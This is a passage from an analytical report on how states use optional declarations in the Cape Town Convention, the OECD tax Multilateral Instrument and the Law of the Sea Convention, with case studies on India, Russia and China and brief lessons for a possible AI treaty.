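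The parties rarely use the convention's opt-outs, as Galbraith's work on framing would suggest. Between about three fifths and four fifths of them accepted each of the four opt-ins in the table, although the same work would suggest that few would. They probably did so because these opt-ins bring a state's airlines cheaper finance.

Twenty-five states chose neither insolvency alternative, but several of them protect lenders by other means. The United States made no declaration because section 1110 of its Bankruptcy Code, the model for Alternative A, already gives aircraft lenders similar rights after 60 days. Malta reported that its own legislation contains Alternative A with a 30-day waiting period. EU countries often legislate instead of making a declaration because EU law limits the declarations they can make. Mexico and Uganda are the only states that chose Alternative B.

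UNIDROIT's *Declarations deposited under the Protocol to the Convention on International Interests* sets out states' choices on insolvency, and its *Declarations deposited under the Cape Town Convention* sets out their choices on court permission. Together with UNIDROIT's list of opt-ins and its separate list of court deadlines, these documents show in full what four large states promised.

| | United States | China | India | Russia |
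|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvency | No declaration | Alternative A, 60 days | Alternative A, two months | Alternative A, 60 days |
| Court permission for remedies | Not required | Required | Not required | Not required |
| De-registration and export authorisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choice of law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Help for foreign courts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deadlines for temporary relief | No declaration | 10 or 30 days | 10 or 30 working days | No declaration |

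China's choices show how a list of options can accommodate a different legal system. China would not let foreign lenders seize aircraft without a judge's approval, but it promised that its judges would grant temporary relief within 10 or 30 days, depending on the type of order.

### A discount for the right declarations

Governments of countries that build aircraft often support foreign airlines' purchases with loans or guarantees, known as export credits, for which the airline pays a premium. To stop governments undercutting one another, the main exporting countries have agreed on minimum premiums in the Aircraft Sector Understanding, which they negotiated at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

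The understanding lowers the minimum premium by up to 10 per cent for airlines in states that have made the "qualifying declarations". Under the 2011 version, such a state must do the following:

- choose Alternative A for all insolvencies, with a waiting period of no more than 60 calendar days;
- opt in to the articles on choice of law and on de-registration and export;
- either let lenders act without court permission or promise temporary court relief within 10 or 30 days, depending on the order;
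- avoid certain declarations that would weaken lenders' remedies.

A state must also put the treaty into effect in its national law. Exporting governments keep a list of the states that qualify and can remove a state that doesn't comply. The understanding therefore gives states a financial reason to choose some of the treaty's options over others, without any amendment to the treaty.

The discount applies to the premium, not to the price of the aircraft or the interest on the loan. If the premium on a $100 million loan came to $8 million, an airline would save at most $800,000. ICAO cites a calculation that Australia's membership would save its airlines $330,000 on a small ATR 72 and $2.5 million on an Airbus A380. It also cites a 2009 estimate that joining would cut the average delay in enforcing a contract from ten months to two. Both are forecasts, and the second looks optimistic after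 what happened in India.

The declarations themselves provide better evidence. More than half of the states that chose Alternative A declared a waiting period of exactly 60 days, the longest that earns the discount. Malaysia first declared 60 working days (about twelve weeks), then cut this to 40 (about eight weeks) in 2007. Egypt and Côte d'Ivoire originally required lenders to go to court but later dropped the requirement. Russia initially left out the articles on choice of law and de-registration, both of which the discount requires, and added them from August 2013. The Cape Town Convention Academic Project's *Country Summary Note Russian Federation* reports that committees of the upper house of parliament expected the additions to benefit Russian aviation.

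States clearly shaped their declarations to suit lenders, but it is harder to tell how much the OECD's discount influenced them. Private lenders also prefer these terms, and export credits now support only a small share of aircraft deliveries. Some states may also have chosen 60-day periods because they copied the model forms or American law. The discount probably mattered most because it gave governments a precise list of what lenders wanted and a financial reason to adopt all of it.

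Choosing the rules that lenders prefer can also hurt an airline's employees, passengers and other creditors, because an airline that loses its fleet in 60 days has little chance of recovering. A government accepts that risk in return for cheaper aircraft, and the airlines that benefit can press for the rules at home.

### Published declarations and an industry index

UNIDROIT publishes the full text of every declaration, with the date and wording of many later changes, so a lender can find out in minutes what a state has promised. UNIDROIT does not certify that the state's courts and officials will keep the promise. When Malta reported that its own legislation gave effect to parts of the protocol, UNIDROIT published the report with a warning that it had not independently confirmed such information.

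The Aviation Working Group (AWG), an industry body, attempts that assessment. Its Cape Town Convention Compliance Index gives each state a numerical score and places it in a band between very low and very high. UNIDROIT's *New proposal on Model Procedural Law Implementing the Cape Town Convention* (2026) describes what the index examines, which includes three matters:

- whether the state has effectively put the treaty into national law;
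- whether the treaty prevails over conflicting national law;
- whether courts and officials apply it according to its terms and purposes.

The AWG draws on legal analysis of each country, information from local lawyers and its own dealings with courts and aviation authorities. It updates the index twice a year. A state with excellent declarations can score badly if its judges ignore them, which makes the index more useful than a count of ratifications. Lenders can use the index to price loans.

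However, the AWG is not a neutral judge, because its members make more money, at less risk, when states protect lenders. It has 50 members, and its board includes people from Airbus, Boeing, Embraer, GE Aerospace, a leasing company and a bank. UNIDROIT asked the industry to form the group in 1994 to contribute to the treaty. The AWG now helps governments write their declarations and model laws, advises them on compliance and then grades the results.

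This interest probably makes the scores strict more often than lenient, because lenders who relied on an inflated score would lose aircraft. The larger concern is that the index treats compliance as success. A judge who gives an airline three more months to reorganise may save jobs, but fails to comply with Alternative A. The index predicts a lender's chances of recovering an aircraft reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to whether the treaty serves a country as a whole.

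UNIDROIT reported in a 2026 proposal that many parties lack the court and administrative procedures to act within the treaty's deadlines or to let lenders recover aircraft without a judge. The treaty defines lenders' rights but leaves most of the procedure to national law, so a state can make every declaration lenders want without creating any means of honouring them. The AWG, joined by the governments of Mexico and the United Kingdom, suggested a model law to provide the missing procedures.

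### India and the Go First insolvency

India was one such state. It joined in 2008 and made nearly every declaration lenders could ask for, but Parliament did not pass a law giving the treaty priority over other Indian statutes. The Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code of 2016, which overrides conflicting laws, then introduced a moratorium during which owners can't recover property held by an insolvent company. In 2018 and again in 2022, the government published draft legislation to give effect to the treaty, but neither version became law.

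Go First, a low-cost airline, applied for insolvency protection on 2 May 2023 and blamed faulty engines for grounding much of its fleet. Lessors began to end their leases and asked the aviation regulator to de-register the aircraft. On 10 May the National Company Law Tribunal accepted the airline's application and imposed the moratorium, and the regulator stopped processing the requests. The lessors could not remove the 54 leased aircraft that the airline held.

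India's declaration gave the airline two months, until about 10 July, to pay its arrears or hand over the aircraft. The aircraft stayed where they were after that date. Lessors complained in court that parts were going missing and that the aircraft were deteriorating. The AWG had meanwhile put India on a watch list with a negative outlook, a public warning to companies leasing aircraft to Indian airlines.

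The government responded on 3 October 2023 by exempting aircraft and engines covered by the treaty from the moratorium. But the people running the insolvency argued that the exemption could not apply to a moratorium already in force. On 26 April 2024 the Delhi High Court ordered the regulator to process the lessors' requests within five working days. By then the lessors had waited almost a year for aircraft that the treaty entitled them to recover in two months. In January 2025 the tribunal ordered the airline's liquidation.

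Parliament settled the underlying conflict in April 2025 with the Protection of Interests in Aircraft Objects Act, which gives the treaty the force of law in India and precedence over inconsistent statutes. Indian officials, courts and lawyers still have to learn to apply the Act, and the AWG has issued a white paper on how they should interpret it. The Act won't be fully tested until another large Indian airline fails.

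The pressure on India to change its law came from lenders, not from a treaty body. The convention has no committee to investigate breaches and gives no international court power over disputes between states. But lenders could charge all Indian airlines more because of what had happened at one. In 2023 IndiGo ordered 500 aircraft and Air India 470, and Indian airlines leased most of their fleets. Even a small rise in rents would have cost the airlines far more than the Go First aircraft were worth to the government. The statute India lacked was also one of the conditions for the OECD discount, and the government cited the discount when it argued for legislation.

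### Russia's foreign-owned aircraft

Russia breached the convention deliberately. Its declarations gave lenders a 60-day limit in insolvency, let them act without court permission and allowed airlines to authorise de-registration and export. It had not promised fast court relief, but this hardly mattered because the government itself stopped the aircraft from leaving.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU banned the supply of aircraft to Russia and gave lessors until 28 March to end existing leases. Western lessors told Russian airlines to return the aircraft. In early March the Russian government banned aircraft exports, and on 14 March President Putin signed a law that let airlines add foreign-owned aircraft to the Russian register. Most of these aircraft were registered in Bermuda, which suspended their airworthiness certificates because it could no longer oversee their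 safety. The airlines kept flying them inside Russia.

Lessors recovered a few aircraft that were outside Russia. Press estimates put those left behind at more than 400, worth nearly $10 billion. The insolvency option did not help their owners, because the airlines were not insolvent. Some airlines could also claim that they had been willing to pay and that sanctions, not missed rent, had ended the leases. But the protocol requires a state's authorities to cooperate with a lender that holds a valid export authorisation, and a general export ban is hard to reconcile with that duty. Owners could have aircraft removed from Bermuda's register, but Bermuda could not make Russia release them.

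The other parties had no useful response under the treaty. Suspending it between themselves and Russia would have removed protection from their own lessors. Russia did not withdraw and was still on UNIDROIT's list of parties in June 2026, with its declarations unchanged.

The bill eventually fell on several parties:

- Lessors bore the initial loss. AerCap, the largest of them, recorded a charge of about $2.7 billion in early 2022.
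- Russia paid for some aircraft. From 2023 a Russian insurer used state money to buy them from their owners, after Western governments had granted exemptions from sanctions. AerCap received $645 million for 17 aircraft and five spare engines that it had leased to Aeroflot.
- Western insurers paid for many others. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on claims of about $4.5 billion by AerCap and other lessors, over 147 aircraft and 16 engines. It found that the Russian government's export ban had caused the loss, so the insurers that covered war and political risks had to pay, up to the limits of their policies. AerCap's share was about $1 billion.

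Lessors bore the losses they could not recover from insurers or Russia. None of the money they did recover came through the treaty. The London court decided its case on the wording of insurance policies, and Russia paid for aircraft that it wanted to keep.

### Why lenders could move India but not Russia

India's government wanted the treaty to work because the country's airlines needed hundreds of new aircraft, and foreign lenders could make every one more expensive. The government had little to lose by returning the Go First fleet, since the airline was already failing and its competitors wanted the market. The main obstacle was a gap in Indian law that Parliament could close.

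Russia was in almost the opposite position. Western governments had already banned their companies from leasing aircraft to Russian airlines, so lenders could not threaten to withhold future business. Returning more than 400 aircraft would have grounded much of the fleet in a country that relies heavily on air travel. The government was also at war and regarded sanctions as a hostile act. The prospect of higher leasing costs later mattered little by comparison.

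The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference was decisive. They suggest that trade benefits protect a treaty best when its members have good relations, and that a reward such as cheap loans or access to AI chips gives a state no reason to comply once a rival government has cut it off. This is a serious weakness for any agreement between the United States and China, because the risk of a breach would be greatest in the kind of crisis that leads governments to cut off such rewards.

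Russia still faced some commercial pressure. Foreign courts could seize a disputed aircraft that landed abroad, so Russian airlines had reason to buy clear ownership, and the state helped them pay. Although the payments began more than a year after the breach, money could still compensate the owners for most of their losses. But if a state broke an AI safety rule and a dangerous system escaped, payment a year later might repair very little of the harm.

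The Indian case suggests a more practical improvement. A treaty could require each state to submit, with its declaration, the national law that gives effect to its choice. UNIDROIT accepted India's declarations in 2008 without asking whether any Indian court could apply them, and the problem emerged only in an insolvency fifteen years later. Only the exporting governments required implementing legislation, and they made it a condition of a discount, not of membership. Such a requirement in the treaty would not have stopped Russia, but it would have revealed the conflict in Indian law before 54 aircraft were stuck on the ground.

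## The OECD tax convention that matches states' choices

The OECD's Multilateral Instrument is a tax convention, and many of its options apply between two states only if both have made compatible choices. Under the Cape Town Convention, by contrast, a state's choice on insolvency binds courts in every other party, whatever those parties chose. More than 100 countries and territories negotiated the Multilateral Instrument. They adopted it in November 2016, and it entered into force in July 2018.

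### One convention that amends many treaties

Most countries have dozens of bilateral tax treaties, each of which divides the right to tax cross-border income between two states. Companies can exploit these treaties through what tax lawyers call treaty shopping. Suppose State A taxes interest paid to foreigners at 30 per cent, but its treaty with State B cuts the rate to 10 per cent. A lender in State C, which has no treaty with A, can get the lower rate by lending through a letterbox company in B. The OECD's *BEPS Multilateral Instrument* cites a conservative estimate from January 2017 that treaty shopping and other ways of shifting profits cost governments between $100 billion and $240 billion a year.

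Governments would need years to close such gaps by renegotiating every treaty separately. The Multilateral Instrument changes existing treaties without separate renegotiation, but only those that both partners have listed, according to Article 2 of the OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Tax Treaty Related Measures*. Each state declares its list of treaties and its choices among the options in a document called a position, which it sends to the OECD.

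### The minimum standard against abuse

When both partners have listed a treaty, it has to meet a minimum standard. Its preamble must state that the two governments do not intend to create opportunities for tax avoidance, including treaty shopping. It also needs a working rule against abuse, for which states have three alternatives:

- The principal purpose test denies a tax benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining the benefit was one of the main purposes of an arrangement. The taxpayer keeps the benefit if granting it would fit the purpose of the treaty's provisions.
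- A state can add a simplified "limitation on benefits" clause to the test. This clause reserves most benefits for residents with a real connection to the country, such as individuals, listed companies and firms with an active business there.
- A state can instead negotiate a detailed limitation on benefits clause with its partner, backed by the principal purpose test or by rules against passing money through a middleman.

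The principal purpose test is the default. International Tax Review's *MLI implementation shakes up international tax treaties* attributes this to practicality, because negotiators would have to tailor a detailed clause to each pair of countries. In the example above, State A could apply the test on its own and charge the letterbox company 30 per cent.

The standard is less strict than it sounds. A state that prefers a detailed clause can exclude the test by reservation. The two partners must then "endeavour" to find a solution that meets the standard, but the convention does not require them to succeed. A state can also leave a treaty off its list, and the convention then does not change that treaty.

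### How two positions combine

The remaining provisions are largely optional. The convention calls its opt-outs reservations, but its text spells out nearly all of them in advance. How two states' choices combine depends on the article:

- Some articles apply unless a state opts out. One state's reservation then removes the article for both.
- Others apply only if both states choose them or identify the same clause of their treaty for amendment.
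- A few choices bind only the state that makes them. Under Article 5, for example, a state can stop exempting its residents' foreign income from tax and give them credit for the foreign tax they have paid. Its partner's residents keep their exemption. The partner can, however, file a reservation that blocks this particular change.

Australia and India, for example, both signed the convention on 7 June 2017 and listed their 1991 tax treaty under it. Australia deposited its final position in September 2018 and India in June 2019. The two tax authorities then agreed on a combined text, the Australian Taxation Office's *Synthesised Text of the MLI and the Agreement*, which shows where their choices matched.

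| Subject | Choices | Result between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Companies resident in both countries (Article 4) | Both identified the old clause for replacement | Applies: the tax authorities try to agree on one country, and without agreement the company gets no relief |
| Sales of shares in companies that mainly own land (Article 9(1)) | Both identified the clause to amend | Applies: the state where the land lies can look back 365 days to see whether the company qualified |
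| A different rule for the same sales (Article 9(4)) | The two did not both choose it | Falls away |
| Warehouses and similar premises (Article 13) | Both chose Option A | Applies: they escape local tax on profits only if their role is preparatory or auxiliary |
| Partnerships and similar entities (Article 3) | At least one state opted out | Falls away |
| Binding arbitration (Part VI) | Australia opted in, India did not | Falls away |

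A match can change whether a warehouse makes a foreign retailer liable for tax. Under the old treaty, a retailer could keep a building in India solely to store and display its goods without owing Indian tax on its business profits. Now it may owe that tax if storage is a central part of its business.

India also made a choice that binds only India, which was to use its own tax year to set when the amended treaty took effect. For taxes that a payer deducts before sending money abroad, Australia applied the amended treaty from 1 January 2020, and India applied it from the start of its tax year that April. If an Australian company paid royalties to an Indian one in February 2020, the amended treaty governed Australia's tax on the payment, but India still applied the old treaty to royalties paid in the opposite direction.

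### What arbitration adds

The 1991 treaty already had a procedure for disputes. A taxpayer who believes that either country has taxed it contrary to the treaty can take the case to its own tax authority within three years. If that authority cannot solve the problem alone, it must try to reach agreement with the other country's authority. But if they fail to agree, the taxpayer may have to pay tax twice on the same income.

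Arbitration closes that gap by letting outsiders decide. The negotiators could not agree to make it compulsory, according to *Mandatory Binding Arbitration in the BEPS Multilateral Instrument*, an article in the journal Intertax, so they put it in an opt-in chapter with further options. The default procedure is "final offer" arbitration, in which each tax authority proposes an outcome and the arbitrators must pick one of the two. The OECD's *BEPS MLI Arbitration Profile United Kingdom* shows that Britain accepts this default except where its treaty partner has reserved the right to a different procedure. A state can also write its own reservations about which disputes go to arbitration, as France did.

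### Why matching shrinks coverage

An option that applies only when both states in a pair choose it covers far fewer relationships than the number of states choosing it suggests. Among *n* parties there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 parties form 4,950 pairs. If 30 of the 100 choose the option, it covers only 435 pairs, or about 9 per cent. At least 71 parties would have to choose it to cover half the pairs.

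The same arithmetic gives opt-outs a large effect. If 30 of the 100 parties decline an article and each refusal removes it for both sides, the article applies in 2,415 pairs, just under half. By contrast, if 30 parties choose an option that binds only the state choosing it, at least one side is bound in 2,535 pairs, or 51 per cent.

The record on arbitration is very close to the invented example. Conventus Law (2017) reported how many states had chosen arbitration when 68 jurisdictions signed the convention on 7 June 2017, and the accounting firm EY (2021) gave a later count. The last row of the table gives the number of arbitration profiles in the OECD's *Signatories and Parties to the Multilateral Convention* (2025).

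| Date | Signatories | Chose arbitration | Share of signatories | Share of possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 68 | 25 | 37% | 13% |
| April 2021 | 95 | 31 | 33% | 10% |
| December 2025 | 107 | 32 | 30% | 9% |

Ninety of the 107 signatories had ratified by December 2025, and 30 of those 90 had chosen arbitration. Those 30 form 435 pairs, or 11 per cent of the 4,005 possible pairs among all 90.

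These percentages probably understate arbitration's share of actual tax treaties, because many pairs of countries have no tax treaty, while the states that chose arbitration are mostly rich and trade heavily with one another. Even so, those 32 states can have at most 496 treaties among themselves, just over a quarter of the roughly 1,850 that the convention covered in 2023. Twelve more countries signed between April 2021 and December 2025, but the number choosing arbitration rose by only one. China, India and Russia have all joined the convention without choosing arbitration.

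Percentages matter less when a treaty depends on one pair of states, as it would if the United States and China each made their consent to AI monitoring conditional on the other's.

### Who joined and which treaties changed

Many states have joined the convention, but the United States has not signed it. Most American tax treaties already contain detailed limitation-on-benefits clauses, so the United States had less to gain from the minimum standard than many other governments did. Because it has not signed, the convention cannot amend any American tax treaty, even if the other party wants it to.

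The double listing requirement removes many more treaties. In a brochure, the OECD reported that members had listed over 2,900 treaties, of which around 1,850 matched. More than a third had therefore been listed by only one party. Squire Patton Boggs' *OECD's Multilateral Instrument Has Been Signed* (2017) reports that Australia listed 43 of its 44 treaties, leaving out only the one with Germany, which was new and already had comprehensive rules against avoidance. Nine of the 43 partners had not signed the convention, and four had signed without listing their treaty with Australia, which left 30 matched treaties.

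Germany used the convention much more cautiously. It has more than 90 tax treaties but at first covered only 14 of them, and it requires a further national law before the changes apply to any treaty. Liebchen, Strotkemper and Lefarth (2026), in *Extension of the German BEPS-MLI Implementation Act to further countries*, found that the changes applied to only nine of the 14. Germany had amended its treaties with Austria and Luxembourg directly, Italy and Turkey had not ratified the convention, and Romania had removed its treaty with Germany from the convention's coverage. In May 2026 Germany's upper house approved adding 62 treaties. For 21 of them, including the one with the United States, the partner is not a party to the convention, so those treaties will not change for now.

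Where the minimum standard applies, other states need to do little to enforce it. A tax authority that suspects treaty shopping can refuse the lower rate and collect the money itself, so each government has a direct financial reason to use the new rule. This probably helped the convention spread without sanctions or inspectors. Neither the number of amended treaties nor the OECD's estimate of lost revenue, which predates the convention's entry into force, shows how much avoidance has stopped.

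### Whether anyone can read the result

The obvious criticism is that this system is complex. To find out which rules govern a payment between Australia and India, a company must read the 1991 treaty, its 2011 amendment, the Multilateral Instrument and both states' positions, and then work out when each change took effect. The answer may differ for another pair of countries. Intertax's article on arbitration questions whether a chapter with so many options, alternatives and reservations can produce a coordinated result.

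The OECD helps users by publishing every state's position, and since 2017 it has run a public database that matches the positions for each pair of states. A new version in June 2023 added historical data, so users can see how the convention applied to a treaty on a past date. The OECD also argues that the convention gives businesses more certainty and spares governments the cost of renegotiating each treaty.

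The database makes the convention far more transparent than most treaties with options, because it shows the combined effect of two states' declarations as well as the declarations themselves. However, the OECD's *MLI Matching Database* describes its results as "projections", and the combined texts that tax authorities publish have no legal force either. According to the Australian–Indian text, the original treaties take precedence over it. Australia later revised how that text presents the rule on splitting up contracts, according to Orbitax's *ATO Publishes Updated Synthesized Texts of Tax Treaties with Denmark and India*. Published positions can also be awkward to use. Czechia's does not follow the standard format, and according to the OECD's list, nobody has merged Czechia's 2024 changes into the original.

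The OECD's reply is convincing about the work saved, since the alternative was well over a thousand separate negotiations. It is less convincing about certainty, because a taxpayer who relies on the database still bears the risk that a court will read the texts differently. Much of this difficulty comes from the number of options and from matching rules that vary by article. A treaty with a few options and one matching rule would be much easier to read.

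## The Law of the Sea Convention and its exits from binding judgment

Unlike the OECD's tax convention, which makes arbitration an opt-in, the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea makes binding judgment the default. Every party accepts the judgment of an international court or tribunal unless it opts out for one of a few listed subjects, such as military activities. An opt-out doesn't release a state from the convention's rules. If a state excludes military activities, its navy must still follow the rules at sea, but other states can't sue the state if the navy breaks them.

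China and Russia have opted out of every listed subject. Other states have sued them anyway, arguing that the disputes fell outside the exclusions.

### The bargain of 1982

Diplomats negotiated the convention from 1973 to 1982, and it took effect in 1994. It gives a coastal state sovereignty over a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles, and rights to the fish, oil and gas in an exclusive economic zone of up to 200. Naval and trading powers accepted these wide zones in return for guaranteed passage for their ships, including through straits. The negotiators regarded such trades as a package that would fail if states could drop the parts they disliked. Article 309 therefore bans reservations unless the convention expressly permits them. Article 310, reproduced in the United Nations' *Declarations and statements*, lets a state make statements when it joins, as long as they do not purport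 to change the legal effect of any provision.

The package would also fall apart if each state could decide for itself what the text meant, so the convention makes judgment compulsory. Two states in dispute must first try to settle it by negotiation or other peaceful means. If they fail, either can bring a case without the other's agreement. Article 287 offers four forums:

- the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a standing court in Hamburg;
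- the International Court of Justice in The Hague;
- an arbitral tribunal, normally of five members, formed for the case under Annex VII of the convention;
- a special arbitral tribunal of experts under Annex VIII, for disputes over fishing, the marine environment, research or shipping.

A state may choose more than one forum. Belgium ranked three when it signed, according to *Declarations made by States Parties under article 287*, a list on the website of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). If two states have chosen the same forum, the case goes there. If they chose differently, or if either chose none, it goes to arbitration under Annex VII unless they agree otherwise, as ITLOS's *Declarations of States Parties* explains. If a government refuses to name an arbitrator, or the two sides can't agree on the rest, the president of ITLOS can appoint them, so a state can't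 block a case by doing nothing.

Article 297 shields some disputes for every party without a declaration, mainly those over a coastal state's decisions on fishing and scientific research in its own zone. Article 298 lists three further groups of disputes, which a state can exclude when it joins or at any later time:

- disputes over sea boundaries between neighbours, or over historic bays and titles, which are claims to areas of sea that rest on long use;
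- disputes over military activities, or over law enforcement connected with the fishing and research that Article 297 shields;
- disputes that the UN Security Council is handling.

A state that excludes boundary disputes must still accept conciliation if negotiations fail and the other state requests it, provided that the dispute arose after the convention took effect and doesn't depend on an unsettled question of who owns land. A panel studies the dispute and issues a report. The two states must then negotiate on the basis of that report, though neither has to accept it. A state that excludes disputes over military activities doesn't have to accept conciliation over them.

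A state that excludes a kind of dispute also can't bring disputes of that kind against other states (*Optional Exceptions to Applicability of Compulsory Procedures Entailing Binding Decisions*, 2009). In October 2012, Ghana was holding an Argentine naval training ship in port on behalf of a creditor. Argentina had excluded disputes over military activities by government vessels, so it withdrew that exclusion with immediate effect and then began a case against Ghana. ITLOS ordered the ship's release that December, and Ghana let it go within days.

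### Who opted out

The convention had 170 parties at the end of November 2024, according to the United Nations. Most have never chosen a forum. Only 79 had made a declaration of any kind when they joined or afterwards, and many of those declarations concern other matters. The default, arbitration under Annex VII, therefore matters a great deal. States had brought 15 such arbitrations by June 2026, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration (2026), an intergovernmental body in The Hague that provides staff and facilities for these cases, had administered 14 of them.

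Far fewer parties have used Article 298. By November 2025, *Declarations made by States Parties under article 298*, which ITLOS also publishes, covered 43 states, or about a quarter of the parties. Twenty-eight exclude disputes over sea boundaries from every binding procedure, and 21 exclude those over military activities. Some of the others reject only one forum. Norway, for example, refuses Annex VII arbitration for these disputes but not the International Court of Justice.

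| State | Sea boundaries and historic titles | Military activities | Related law enforcement | Matters before the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Russia | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| France | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| United Kingdom | Not excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Ukraine | Excluded | Excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |
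| India, Japan, Germany, Netherlands, Philippines | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |

All four permanent members of the Security Council that have joined the convention exclude military activities from binding judgment. The states that accept judgment on these activities mostly have smaller navies, although India and Japan are exceptions.

The fifth, the United States, has neither signed nor joined the convention. In 2007 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a resolution that would have allowed the president to join, but the full Senate never voted on it. Under the resolution, the United States would have excluded every subject in Article 298. It would also have insisted that each state alone decides whether its activities are military, and that no court can review the decision.

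### The Philippines and China

The Philippines began arbitration in January 2013, after Chinese ships had taken control of Scarborough Shoal, a fishing ground west of Luzon. China refused to take part. It argued in a position paper of December 2014 that the case was really about sovereignty over islands, which the convention does not govern, and about sea boundaries, which China had excluded in 2006. A government's absence doesn't stop an Annex VII arbitration, but the arbitrators must satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction. They examined China's paper as a formal objection.

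In 2015 and 2016 the arbitrators interpreted China's exclusions narrowly, though not always against China:

- On boundaries, they separated the question of whether a reef is entitled to a 200-mile zone from the task of drawing a line where two zones overlap. They found that none of the disputed Spratly Islands was entitled to such a zone. China therefore had no zone overlapping the Philippines' around Mischief Reef, and there was no boundary to draw.
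- On historic titles, they held that the exclusion covers claims amounting to sovereignty over the sea. China claimed rights to fish and oil inside the "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the South China Sea on its maps, and the arbitrators regarded these as something less than title.
- On military activities, they declined to judge a standoff at Second Thomas Shoal, where Chinese government ships had confronted a detachment of Philippine marines. But they did judge China's construction of an artificial island at Mischief Reef, because Chinese officials had repeatedly described its purpose as civilian.

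The award of 12 July 2016 went heavily in the Philippines' favour. The arbitrators found no legal basis for China to claim historic rights to resources inside the line beyond what the convention allows. They also found that China had violated the Philippines' rights at Mischief Reef, unlawfully kept Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal and severely damaged coral reefs. They mostly declared what the law was, and did not order China to pay compensation or dismantle the artificial island.

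China called the award null and void and has never accepted it. In late 2016 its coastguard let Filipino fishermen return to the waters around Scarborough Shoal, but only after a new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, had set the award aside to improve relations. The access did not last. In August 2025 a Chinese warship and a Chinese coastguard ship collided near the shoal while chasing a Philippine vessel, and the next month China announced a nature reserve there. Ten years after the award, China still holds Mischief Reef.

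The 2016 South China Sea award changed what other governments said. In 2020 Indonesia relied on it in a diplomatic note rejecting China's nine-dash line, and the United States endorsed its main findings on maritime claims. The Philippines wrote the award's rulings into national law in 2024. These steps make it harder for China to win acceptance of its claims, but they haven't made China withdraw any of its ships.

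### The Netherlands and Russia

In September 2013, activists from the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship registered in the Netherlands, tried to climb a Russian oil platform in the Arctic. Russian forces boarded the ship in Russia's exclusive economic zone and detained all 30 people on board. The Netherlands began arbitration two weeks later, and Russia refused to take part.

Russia relied on its 1997 declaration, which excludes disputes over law enforcement "in regard to the exercise of sovereign rights or jurisdiction". Article 298 lets a state exclude law enforcement disputes only where they concern the fishing and research matters that Article 297 exempts. In November 2014 the arbitrators held that Russia could exclude only what the convention allowed, and that a dispute over an oil protest concerned neither fishing nor research. The declaration had been public for sixteen years when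 the case began. An early check of declarations against the treaty would have exposed the problem before anyone relied on it.

In November 2013, ITLOS had already ordered Russia to release the ship and everyone on board once the Netherlands posted a bond of €3.6 million, which it did. Russian courts had started granting bail days before the order, and an amnesty in December let the detainees leave the country. The ship did not sail home until August 2014. Russia never acknowledged that it was carrying out the order, and the approaching Winter Olympics in Sochi gave it another reason to be lenient.

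The arbitrators ruled in 2015 that Russia had unlawfully boarded and seized the ship, and in 2017 they awarded the Netherlands about €5.4 million plus interest. In 2019 the two governments announced a settlement that closed the case, under which Russia paid €2.7 million, half of the award before interest. Russia had rejected the proceedings throughout, but it probably agreed to pay because the amount was small and it wanted to end an irritation with a trading partner.

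### Ukraine and Russia

On 24 November 2018 three Ukrainian naval vessels left Odesa for ports on the Sea of Azov, which they could reach only through the Kerch Strait, between Crimea and the Russian mainland. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on the Preliminary Objections of the Russian Federation* (2022) recounts what followed. Russian crews told the Ukrainians that the approach was temporarily closed. The Ukrainians eventually turned back, but the Russians ordered them to stop, then seized the vessels and arrested the 24 servicemen on board. Russia's security service opened a criminal case for illegal border crossing and kept the vessels as evidence.

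Ukraine began arbitration on 1 April 2019, arguing that foreign naval vessels are immune from arrest. Both states had excluded disputes over military activities from binding judgment, so jurisdiction depended on whether the incident was military. Ukraine had to argue that an encounter between its navy and Russian forces was law enforcement. Russia argued that it was military, even though it was prosecuting the sailors as ordinary border violators.

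Ukraine also asked ITLOS for interim measures. Russia sent a written memorandum but did not attend the hearing. On 25 May 2019, 39 days after the request, ITLOS ordered Russia to release the vessels and the servicemen immediately. The tribunal's provisional view was that the events looked more like law enforcement than a military operation. The servicemen went home in a prisoner exchange that September, and Russia returned the vessels in November. Ukraine's new president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was negotiating with Moscow at the time, and those talks may explain the releases better than the order does.

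In June 2022 the arbitrators unanimously divided the incident in two. The events of 25 November counted as military until some time after the Ukrainian vessels left anchorage area 471. What happened after the arrest was not military, and the arbitrators could judge it. They said they would hear the full case before deciding exactly when the military phase ended.

Russia took part in the arbitration for five years. In 2023 it challenged two arbitrators who had voted for a declaration by an association of international lawyers on Russian aggression in Ukraine. Two of the three remaining arbitrators upheld the challenge in March 2024. When the president of ITLOS appointed replacements that August, Russia rejected them and suspended its participation, though it kept sending objections. The reconstituted tribunal ruled in July 2025, by four votes to one, that it was properly formed.

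The arbitrators scheduled the main hearing for January 2026, postponed it when the Russian-appointed arbitrator withdrew because of ill health, and then rescheduled it for 9 and 10 July. As of June 2026, more than seven years after Ukraine began the case, they had not decided whether Russia broke the convention or how far the military exclusion extends.

### Arguments over where an exclusion ends

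States opt out of binding judgment on the subjects where they most expect conflict. If a serious conflict then arises, the other side has a strong reason to present it as something else, such as a fishing, environmental or police matter. The conflict still comes before judges, starting with a separate case about what the exclusion covers.

Judges do not always agree on which disputes a state's opt-out covers. ITLOS and the arbitrators disagreed in part about the Kerch Strait incident, although ITLOS had made only a preliminary assessment. *The Scope of Compulsory Jurisdiction and Exceptions Thereto* (2021), an empirical study of the convention's cases, finds their decisions hard to reconcile in many respects. A government deciding whether to join or opt out therefore can't be certain which disputes its declaration will exempt.

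How a state labels a project can also affect whether arbitrators can take a case about it. Chinese officials called the Mischief Reef project civilian, presumably to reassure neighbours, which helped the arbitrators take the case. A government that learned from this would describe its next project as military from the start. An AI treaty with a similar military exemption could lead governments to move laboratories into their defence ministries, where outsiders would find them harder to check.

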